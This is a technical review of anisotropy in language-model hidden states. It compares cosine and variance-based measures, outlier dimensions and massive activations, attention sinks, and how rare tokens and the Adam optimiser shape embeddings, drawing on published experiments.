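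The baseline also varies by language. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, languages with less text available online had higher random-pair cosines in most layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine was −0.93 at a quarter of the depth and −0.95 at the last layer. A baseline computed on English would therefore be too low for Luganda or Wolof in that model. The correlation is weaker in Gemma 3, and in the 4B version it reverses to +0.80 at a quarter of the depth. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because Amharic did not fit the pattern. Amharic is the only one of the 30 languages that does not use the Latin script, and it shares no tokens with the others.

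### The last layer and the growth of length

After the last layer, a transformer normalises the hidden state once more before computing a prediction. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because this step drastically alters its hidden states. A steep change in anisotropy at the last layer may therefore come from the final normalisation rather than the layer itself.

Normalisation divides each state by its length, which leaves cosines unchanged, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can change them. In the earlier example with an expected cosine of 0.90, suppose that the common mean, of length 30, lies along one coordinate and the varying part, of length 10, lies along the others. If the final normalisation multiplies the mean's coordinate by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean shrinks to length 3 and the expected cosine falls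 to 9/109 ≈ 0.08.

A similar effect could contribute to the drop in Gemma 3. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* suggests other reasons, such as Gemma's large vocabulary, which requires final states that are easier to tell apart. In GPT-2, the final normalisation cannot explain the whole rise, because the rise starts at layer 8.

Length itself changes much more steadily than cosine. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average length of the last token's state grew across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, in line with earlier reports for other models. The distances between states grew in a similar pattern. This is what one would expect when cosines stay flat, because two states of equal length are separated by

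$$\|h-h'\| = \|h\|\sqrt{2(1-\cos(h,h'))}$$

The distance between two hidden states of equal length is 1.26 times that length at a cosine of 0.2, and 0.63 times at a cosine of 0.8. If the length doubles at a fixed cosine, the distance doubles too. Distances that grow with depth are therefore weak evidence that a model is separating its inputs more clearly. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model may expand its states to tell contexts apart, but they present this as an intuition and did not test it.

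Growing distances also affect estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. Common estimators use the ratio between a point's distances to its nearest neighbours, and their estimates rise in early layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true value cannot rise from layer to layer if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as most standard components do. They conclude that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

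### Why the measures disagree

IsoScore, unlike the random-pair cosine, ignores the common mean. To compute it, one rotates the cloud so that its axes are the principal components and lists the d variances. One then scales this list to length √d and takes its distance from a list of d ones, which is what equal variances would give. Dividing by the largest possible distance, √(2(d − √d)), gives the isotropy defect δ, which lies between 0 and 1. The score is

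$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\left(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt{d})\right)^2-d}{d(d-1)}$$

This looks complicated but reduces to something familiar. The squared distance between the scaled list and the ones is 2(d − S), where S is the sum of the scaled variances, so the large bracket is simply S. The square of S equals d times the effective dimension d_eff from the previous section. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{d_{\mathrm{eff}}-1}{d-1}$$

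IsoScore is thus the effective dimension, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The earlier cloud with 100 coordinates and an effective dimension of 3.9 scores 0.03. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the same score would mean an effective dimension of about 124, so a small difference in IsoScore can mean a difference of dozens in effective dimension.

Average cosine and IsoScore can vary independently in real models. At a quarter of the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, the amount of text in a language had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the average cosine but only −0.26 with IsoScore. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* reports that when Qwen3 8B was trained further with a penalty on high cosines, its average cosine in the last layer fell by 0.69, but its IsoScore did not change to three decimal places.

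Measures of variance also differ on how anisotropy changes with depth. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) centred hidden states from Wikipedia text and computed the share of variance along the first principal component. This share peaked in the middle layers of decoders, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Falcon, and was more even across the layers of encoders. Bihani and Rayz found the same peak in GPT-2, where the top ten components explained up to 97% of the variance and the first one dominated in layers 3 to 8. Ethayarajh's average cosine stayed flat at 0.6 in roughly those layers, well below its value in the final layer.

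In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) found that variance was most even around or beyond the middle of the network, roughly where Razzhigaev and colleagues found it most concentrated. They recorded the last token's hidden state for multiple-choice prompts in five decoders from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. After its peak, IsoScore dropped sharply, between layers 16 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B. Schulte and Rügamer, who also used only last tokens, similarly report that variance spreads over more directions in early layers and becomes more concentrated later.

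A few very long states could explain this contradiction. Suppose eight of 4,096 sampled states come from the first position of a text. These eight have length 1,000 and point the same way, while the others have length 10 and point in random directions. The eight contribute 8,000,000 to the total squared length and the rest about 409,000, so one direction accounts for 95% of the variance. The average random-pair cosine stays near zero because almost no pair contains two of the eight. A sample of last tokens would contain no first-position states. A sample of running Wikipedia text probably includes some, though none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

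In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) limited the effect of such outliers by scaling every state to length 1 before computing the participation ratio. In the example, this would reduce the contribution of the eight long states to 0.2%. They also show that the profile across layers depends on which tokens are compared. When all the sampled tokens were full stops at the end of different Wikipedia passages, the effective dimension rose and fell in early layers and then levelled off. When the tokens came from three positions earlier, and so were not all the same, the profile was broader and often had several peaks.

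Some studies count how many principal components cover most of the variance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) applies this to the updates that layers add to the residual stream of a Llama model, not to the hidden states. About 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions cover most of the variance in one layer's updates. The updates of adjacent layers on different tokens had an average cosine of −0.004, which would look isotropic if random pairs were the only measure. But the standard deviation of these cosines was 0.033, twice the value for an isotropic space and about what vectors spread evenly over 940 dimensions would give.

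A low average cosine can also hide separate clusters. Suppose the hidden states form ten equally large clusters whose centres have length 30 and lie at right angles to one another, and each state deviates from its centre by a random vector of length 10. The expected cosine is 0.90 for two states from the same cluster and zero for two from different clusters, so the average over all pairs is only 0.09. Bihani and Rayz report this pattern in ELECTRA, an encoder with low random-pair cosine but dense, well-separated clusters.

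In the example, the states in each cluster are spread perfectly evenly around that cluster's own centre, a property called local isotropy. Razzhigaev and colleagues credit Cai, Huang, Bian and Church's *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) with linking this property to the expressiveness of transformers. States can be unevenly spread overall and still use many directions locally. Subtracting one common mean would leave the clusters in place, so a projection could still differ between two inputs merely because they belong to different clusters.

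### Speech, images and Mamba

Anisotropy also appears in speech and image transformers. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in text, speech and image models. The average was at least 0.2 in every layer of the three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. Results for image models varied more. In all layers, MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low averages, while other image models had strongly anisotropic layers.

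They also tested text models that work on characters or bytes. All of them had high cosine similarities in at least one layer, and those that both read and predicted characters or bytes seemed to have higher ones than the rest. One existing explanation for anisotropy was that rare words in the vocabulary push all the vectors in a shared direction. Under that explanation, models that read and predict single bytes should have been much less anisotropic, because they have no rare words.

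Most of the convolutional image networks in the same study were nearly isotropic. Some of them use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean, but ConvNeXt does not and was also isotropic.

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) measures anisotropy in Mamba, a language model that, unlike a transformer, has no attention. Mamba keeps a fixed-size state, updates it with each token and computes an output from it. In Mamba-130M, the raw states at the end of different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 over 1,000 pairs. When Wagh and Singh instead averaged the outputs for all tokens in each sentence, ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.453. They conclude that the raw state is anisotropic but the model as a whole is not.

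The finding that the raw states are nearly identical is well supported, but the contrast with the averaged outputs is doubtful. Ten sentences make only 45 pairs. On 1,500 pairs from STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, the averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966. The STS-B pairs are matched rather than random, which raises the cosine, but many of them have little in common.

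### Cause and harm

The same experiment shows how little a high average cosine reveals about usefulness. Wagh and Singh also tested RoBERTa, an encoder of similar size, and compared each method's cosines with the human similarity ratings:

| Sentence vector | Average cosine | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, averaged outputs | 0.9966 | 0.236 |
| Mamba, final raw state | 0.9992 | 0.281 |
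| RoBERTa, first token | 0.9985 | 0.532 |
| RoBERTa, average of all tokens | 0.9839 | 0.650 |

The average cosine of RoBERTa's first-token vectors falls between those of the two Mamba methods, but RoBERTa's ranking of the pairs agrees with human judgments about twice as well. This is possible because a mean shared by all the vectors doesn't necessarily change how the pairs rank.

Vectors can still hold information when the cosine between them is 0.9999. A classifier on Mamba's raw states reached 79.0% accuracy on sentiment in a single run, against 84.4% for the averaged outputs, so the small remaining differences between the states must have carried much of the sentiment. But in a test of grammatical acceptability, a classifier on the same kind of state gave the same answer for all 1,043 sentences, which Wagh and Singh attribute to the nearly constant input.

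Feng and colleagues reached a similar result with Llama models. They compared versions with different additional training, and classifiers trained to predict properties of words from hidden states generally did best on the version with the highest random-pair cosines. In their 2024 follow-up, Godey and colleagues note that nobody had shown that anisotropy harms language modelling itself. Raw cosines can still mislead researchers, even when the model works well.

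Comparisons between trained models are also weak evidence about causes, because the models differ in many ways at once. Bihani and Rayz found higher cosines in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA, and attributed the difference to whether a model learns from context in one direction or both. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues expected that letting Llama's tokens attend in both directions would reduce anisotropy. But after the extra training this required, Sheared-Llama had higher random-pair cosines in every layer.

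In low-resource languages, hidden states have higher cosine similarities and models perform worse, but scarce training data could cause both without either causing the other.

Coskun and colleagues found that, across five models, a steeper drop in IsoScore went with higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions (a rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy). At the layer where IsoScore dropped, the states began to cluster by answer. In Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from the intermediate states jumped from 33% to 96% on one test set. When they intervened to keep the variance more even at that layer, the clusters broke up and the model's accuracy fell significantly. At least in this case, part of the uneven variance was the signal that separated the answers.

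## What removing single dimensions shows

Coskun and colleagues intervened on the spread of variance at one layer. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel had used a more targeted intervention, removing single coordinates. They wanted to know how much of the inflated cosine similarity comes from a few outlier dimensions, and whether the model's predictions depend on those dimensions.

### One contribution per coordinate

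A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each term in the cosine sum is one coordinate's contribution. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), each coordinate contributes 12/25 = 0.48, for a total of 0.96. Averaging the term for coordinate i over many random pairs gives its contribution to the average cosine. If all states have similar lengths, its share of that average is about μ_i²/‖μ‖², where μ is the mean state, because the parts that vary between states average out. The shares therefore measure how much of the common mean lies along a few coordinates.

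Timkey and van Schijndel measured each coordinate's share of the average cosine similarity in the 12-layer, 768-coordinate versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They ran 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles through each model, in inputs of 128 tokens, and drew 500,000 random pairs. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, its two most anisotropic, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% and 99.6% respectively. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied about 27% each. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, had an average cosine of 0.13, and its largest coordinate supplied 3% of that.

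Removing the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine left it at or below 0.25 in every layer of all four models. Occurrences of the same word in different sentences then became more alike than random words, even in GPT-2's last layer, where Ethayarajh had found words to be almost as context-specific as possible.

### Driving the average and driving the variation

Their second test measures how much the largest contributors affect which pairs look more similar than others. They computed the cosines of the same pairs with and without those coordinates, then squared the correlation between the two sets. The result is the share of variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

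| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of it from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top coordinate | Without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 6 | 0.49 | 35% | 74% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 97% | 35% |
| BERT, 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

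In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate out of 768 almost entirely determines which pairs have high cosines. In GPT-2's layer 6, three coordinates account for most of the average cosine, but the other 765 explain about two thirds of the variation in cosine between pairs.

A coordinate can supply all of the average cosine similarity and still account for little of the variance in the cosines. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 30 and the other 767 each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The expected cosine is about 900/(900 + 767) = 0.54, all of it from the first coordinate. If that coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, it accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the cosines. If its standard deviation is 3, it accounts for roughly four fifths, though the average cosine is nearly the same.

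A coordinate that only raises the average cosine similarity, like any shared mean, does not change how pairs rank by similarity. If the coordinate also makes similarity vary from pair to pair, it changes the ranking, and subtracting the average similarity of random pairs does not restore the original order.

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were constant, the average cosine would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.88, so the coordinate's value must differ a good deal between tokens.

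Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper reports the same values for removing three coordinates as for removing five in all four transformers. For RoBERTa and XLNet, it also reports the same values for cosine as for Euclidean distance in every layer, so at least one set is probably a copying error. This second problem does not affect BERT's 4.6%.

### Do predictions depend on the same coordinates?

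Next, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and compared the model's predictions before and after. They measured the change by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If P(w) is the original probability of token w and Q(w) its probability after the intervention, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose the model originally gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the intervention changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76.

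Removing a coordinate that dominates cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, measured over 10,000 predictions per model. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT's last layer. Removing a dominant coordinate often changed predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but much less than its share of the cosine would suggest. Influence here is relative to the average coordinate, so a coordinate with 20 times the average influence would still have only 2.6% of the total influence of 768 coordinates.

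In apparent contrast, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that disabling two coordinates makes BERT much worse at predicting hidden words. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers searched for coordinates where both values were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers, and found two in BERT-base, 308 and 381. Setting both values to zero for these coordinates in all 12 layers raised BERT's loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 10% to 1%. The same procedure raised RoBERTa's loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Removing two random coordinates hardly affected either model.

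Removing the two coordinates from a fine-tuned BERT lowered its score on STS-B, the sentence-similarity dataset, by 44 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning, no task's score fell by more than 2.9 points. So the fine-tuned model depends heavily on these coordinates, but BERT can learn the tasks using the others.

### How far layer, model and method explain the disagreement

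The number of layers modified explains much of the disagreement. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened on one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues intervened on all layers at once. A change to a late layer can disrupt only the few layers after it. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT's two coordinates in only the last layer, the loss hardly changed. Zeroing them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, still far below the 4.53 for all twelve.

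The two studies conflict most sharply on XLNet, whose loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4 when Kovaleva and colleagues removed two coordinates. Both studies used the 12-layer version and zeroed its normalisation parameters, so the difference must come from something else. It could come from the number of layers they altered or from their choice of coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity, while Kovaleva and colleagues selected the ones whose removal did the most damage, so the two studies may have removed different coordinates.

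For GPT-2, the two studies largely agree. Removing the most harmful coordinate of a 770-million-parameter version raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute this small increase to the model's size. Removing six coordinates at once raised the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, more than 300-fold. (A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) Timkey and van Schijndel removed coordinates one at a time, so they could not have detected a joint effect like this.

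### Setting to zero and setting to the mean

Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average value and its variation. A model might depend on the average as a constant even if the variation carries no information about the text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a single coordinate's value at one token that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at that layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Its massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

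Setting the four massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no damage. Setting the four massive activations to their average values over other texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model evidently depends on these values as constants, much like a bias term.

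Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText for some of them:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
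| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their mean is harmless in every model tested, but the damage from zeroing them ranges from none to total collapse, even within the Gemma 3 family. Owen and colleagues could not find a clear indicator of which models collapse. GPT-2 was barely affected, like OPT, and its perplexity changed by less than 1%. This supports Timkey and van Schijndel's result for GPT-2, since it comes from a different kind of intervention in an earlier layer.

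The effect also depends on whether the change is made before or after normalisation. Sun and colleagues changed the residual stream before normalisation. Suppose a state has one coordinate of 2,000 and 4,095 coordinates of about 0.5. Normalisation divides each coordinate by the state's root-mean-square size, about 31, which shrinks the small ones to 0.016. If the large coordinate is set to zero, the root-mean-square size falls to 0.5 and the small coordinates become about 1, some sixty times larger than before, so the next layer receives a very different input. Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed a scaling factor and bias, which are applied after the division, so the other coordinates keep their values within that normalisation step.

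The damage to BERT from removing its outlier dimensions doesn't show that they carry information about the text. Kovaleva and colleagues removed each dimension's constant value along with any variation around it, as did Timkey and van Schijndel. Setting the same coordinates to their means in all layers would show the effect of removing only the variation.

The massive-activation result also can't be assumed to hold for outlier dimensions. An outlier dimension can be large for most tokens (up to 95% of them in BERT), while massive activations occur at very few, although *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes the two as the same phenomenon. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B that are large at many tokens, and none of these contained a massive activation.

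### First tokens, punctuation and attention sinks

In all four models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, the outlier dimensions respond especially to full stops or to the first position of the input. The values of such a dimension often form two groups, one for these tokens and one for the rest. When that dimension accounts for most of the variation in cosine similarity, a high similarity may mean only that both tokens are full stops.

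First tokens are also common attention sinks. In attention, each token divides a total weight of 1 among itself and the earlier tokens. A sink gets a large part of this weight from later tokens, whatever the text is about. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) reports that in GPT-2, the average weight was 0.403 on the first token and 0.003 on each of the next three.

Massive activations help produce sinks. In LLaMA-2-7B, normalising the state of a token with massive activations leaves a vector in which all but two entries are close to zero. This vector is nearly the same for every text, so later layers can learn to direct attention to it. The sink's contribution to the other tokens is also nearly constant. Sun and colleagues suggest that models use the first token as a sink because every later token can attend to it, and full stops because they carry little meaning.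 However, a sink does not strictly require a massive activation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed each without the other by changing how they built and trained the model.

Including first tokens can change a measured average considerably, and whether it rises or falls depends on the measure. Suppose that ordinary tokens have an average cosine of 0.60 with one another, first tokens have a cosine of 1 with one another, and the cosine between a first token and an ordinary token is zero. Including first tokens then lowers the average over random pairs from 0.60 to 0.59 in texts of 128 tokens, and to about 0.48 in texts of eight tokens.

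The effect on the common mean can be much worse, because massive activations make first-token states so long. In LLaMA-2-7B, the two largest values average about 2,557 and −1,507, which gives a length of nearly 3,000. Suppose ordinary states have length 20 and point in random directions, so that their average cosine is zero. If one token in 128 is a first token of length 3,000, the common mean has a length of 3,000/128 ≈ 23. Subtracting it shifts every ordinary state by 23 in the same direction, and their average cosine becomes

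$$\frac{23.4^2}{23.4^2+20^2}\approx 0.58$$

In this case, centring creates the anisotropy it is meant to remove. The first token also distorts average projections. In 4,096 dimensions, its state of length 3,000 typically has a projection of magnitude 47 onto an unrelated direction, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary token's state of length 20. Over a 128-token text, the first token shifts the average by 47/128 ≈ 0.37, which is more than a typical ordinary token's projection.

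Leaving out the first position does not always exclude the massive activations, so checking the length of each hidden state is safer than relying on position. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Mistral-7B they occur at the first full stop if the text begins with an ordinary word, and at the special start token if it begins with that. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the input included the start token. In the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, even ordinary words such as "cold" can have them.

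This also matters for some concept directions. Marks and Tegmark read a statement's truth from the hidden state at its full stop. In LLaMA-2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, but in LLaMA-2-70B they also occur at punctuation. If their value at the full stop were constant across statements, it would cancel in the difference in means but not in a raw projection or a cosine.

### Current models and the two positions

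Recent work finds massive activations in current models, but the coordinates differ from model to model, even between LLaMA-2-7B and 13B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP of the seventh of 36 layers adds the large values, and the last two layers cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that they appear within one layer and then keep a stable direction. However, Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-7B. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports a dominant coordinate in late layers of XLSR-53, a speech transformer with an average random-pair cosine of 0.46.

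These results do not establish that a few coordinates inflate the cosines between ordinary tokens in current language models. Llama 3 8B has massive activations, yet Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine of only about 0.2 between last tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. A coordinate can be very large at the first token but not at other tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is essentially an artefact of a few coordinates and not a global property of the space. Two other groups come closer to treating it as global. Godey and colleagues argue that it is inherent to self-attention, and Biś and colleagues (2021) attribute much of it to a shift that all vectors share.

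For the average cosine, part of this dispute depends on the choice of axes. A common mean is a single vector, so in any model one can rotate the space until the mean lies along one axis, and that coordinate would then account for essentially all of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in their four models the mean already lies close to a few of the existing axes. Their variance test is stronger evidence for the artefact view, because a shared shift alone would not determine which pairs look similar. On the other side, average cosines of up to 0.25 remained after they removed five coordinates, and these are too large to ignore.

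Current models may not all be alike in this respect. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran sentences in ten languages through 21 models and counted the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance at one layer:

| Model | Average random-pair cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
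|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine, but almost all the variance in Qwen3 lies along two directions, while in OPT it is spread over most of the space. The Qwen3 result seems to fit the artefact view, though first tokens alone could produce it, since they would account for 99% of the variance in the example with states of length 3,000. OPT looks more like a shift of the whole space, but its common mean could still lie along a few coordinates. This can't be determined from the number of components, because principal component analysis subtracts the mean first.

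## What training experiments say about the causes

Researchers have attributed the common mean of a model's hidden states to rare tokens, the optimiser and self-attention. The cleanest way to test one of these causes is to train two models that differ only in that factor. Few studies do this, and the largest such test measured vocabulary embeddings, not hidden states.

### Rare tokens

To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final hidden state h with the output embedding e_i of every token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p_i by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Many models reuse their input embeddings as output embeddings, a practice called weight tying.

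If t is the token that actually comes next, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output embeddings by

$$\Delta e_t = \eta\,(1-p_t)\,h, \qquad \Delta e_i = -\eta\,p_i\,h \quad (i \neq t)$$

Each training step moves the output embedding of the correct token towards the hidden state h and every other embedding away from it. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) argue in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that this drives the embeddings of rare tokens together. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push it away from the hidden state. If the hidden states share a direction, these pushes add up, and all rare tokens drift the opposite way. In a six-layer translation model, almost all pairs of word embeddings had positive cosine similarity, whereas the output vectors of a small image classifier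 with only a few classes were spread around the origin.

Their proof covers a token that never occurs in training. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the token's embedding moves further along that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin. A final LayerNorm nearly guarantees this. Its output has coordinates h_i = g_i z_i + b_i, where z is the re-centred and rescaled state, whose coordinates sum to zero, and g and b are learned. Dividing by g_i and summing gives

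$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{g_i} = \sum_i z_i + \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every input, so the vector with coordinates 1/g_i has the same dot product with every hidden state. Unless that dot product is zero, either this vector or its negative meets the condition. Gao and colleagues also analyze tokens that are rare but do occur. They hold all other parameters fixed and show that, under some smoothness conditions, the best embedding for such a token is close to that of a token that never occurs.

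The argument assumes that the hidden states already share a component. It can explain why embeddings cluster, but not where the hidden states' common mean came from. The shared component may also be tiny, since the proof only requires it to be nonzero. RMSNorm does not guarantee a nonzero shared component, because it neither re-centres the state nor adds a bias.

Biś and colleagues (2021) call the push away from other tokens' hidden states the common enemy effect. According to Godey and colleagues, they found that the vectors drift together in one direction and are almost perfectly isotropic once their mean is subtracted. This result fits the rare-token account, but it would also fit any other process that adds the same vector to all the vectors.

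Token frequency may also cause the outlier dimensions. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links these dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training data. Some of the dimensions matter most to predictions in the middle layers, where their correlation with frequency also peaks. Others matter more towards the final layers, although their correlation with frequency weakens there. Puccetti and colleagues attribute the outliers to skewed token frequencies and not to the transformer architecture. The evidence is correlational, and the second group fits this explanation less well. A direct test would train the same model on text with more even token frequencies. It might not need a full training run, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that outlier dimensions emerge early in training.

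### The optimiser

The updates to the output embeddings add up to zero, because 1 − p_t equals the sum of the other probabilities. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the mean embedding therefore doesn't change under plain gradient descent (SGD). A rare token's embedding is pushed away from nearly every hidden state, but each push is proportional to the token's probability and so is usually tiny.

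Language models are usually trained with Adam rather than SGD. Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, which makes the steps of rarely updated parameters larger. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 for the correct token, 0.3 for a common wrong one and 0.1 for a rare wrong one. Leaving out the learning rate, SGD moves their embeddings by +0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, where h is the hidden state. These steps sum to zero, so the mean embedding stays where it is. If the running average is 100 times smaller for the rare token than for the other two, Adam makes its step ten times larger relative to theirs. The steps are then in the proportions +0.4h, −0.3h and −1.0h, which no longer sum to zero, so the mean embedding moves away from h.

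Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the running average was roughly proportional to a token's frequency (R² averaged 0.85 in linear fits). A token 100 times rarer therefore gets steps about ten times larger for the same gradient.

This shows that the mean can move under Adam, but not that it must move far. If h pointed in a random direction at every step, most of the shifts would cancel, so a large drift also requires hidden states that share a direction. Adam may therefore amplify an existing asymmetry rather than create one.

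Coupled Adam replaces each token's running average with the mean over the whole vocabulary, so that the updates to the output embeddings again sum to zero. All other parameters keep standard Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differ only in this respect. The table gives the mean-norm ratio, here of the embeddings, and the loss:

| Model and training tokens | Ratio, Adam | Ratio, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
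|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M, 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B, 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6B, 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3B, 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Changing the optimiser removes most of the shared shift at every model size, which is strong evidence that Adam's scaling causes the shift in the embeddings. The effect on model quality is much less clear. The two smaller models improve modestly, averaged over three runs. The results for the four larger models come from single runs, and their loss gets slightly worse with shorter training and hardly changes with longer training.

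If all the vectors had the same length, the average cosine would equal the squared ratio, which is about 0.67 for the 125M model under Adam and 0.17 for the 2.6B model trained on 210 billion tokens. The larger models use a different architecture, dataset and batch size, so size alone may not explain the difference.

In the 125M model, the optimiser also affected which tokens had long embeddings. The correlation between an embedding's length and its token's frequency was −0.66 under Adam and +0.77 under Coupled Adam. Rarer tokens therefore tended to have longer embeddings under Adam, as one would expect if they had moved furthest. Such an uneven offset can distort comparisons between embeddings. On word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the cosines of the 125M model's embeddings correlated with the ratings at only 0.05 under Adam, compared with 0.57 under Coupled Adam.

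Training the embeddings of the 125M model with SGD kept the ratio at 0.02 or below, as the derivation predicts. With a tuned learning rate, the model's loss at 20 billion tokens was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for Coupled Adam and 3.03 for Adam.

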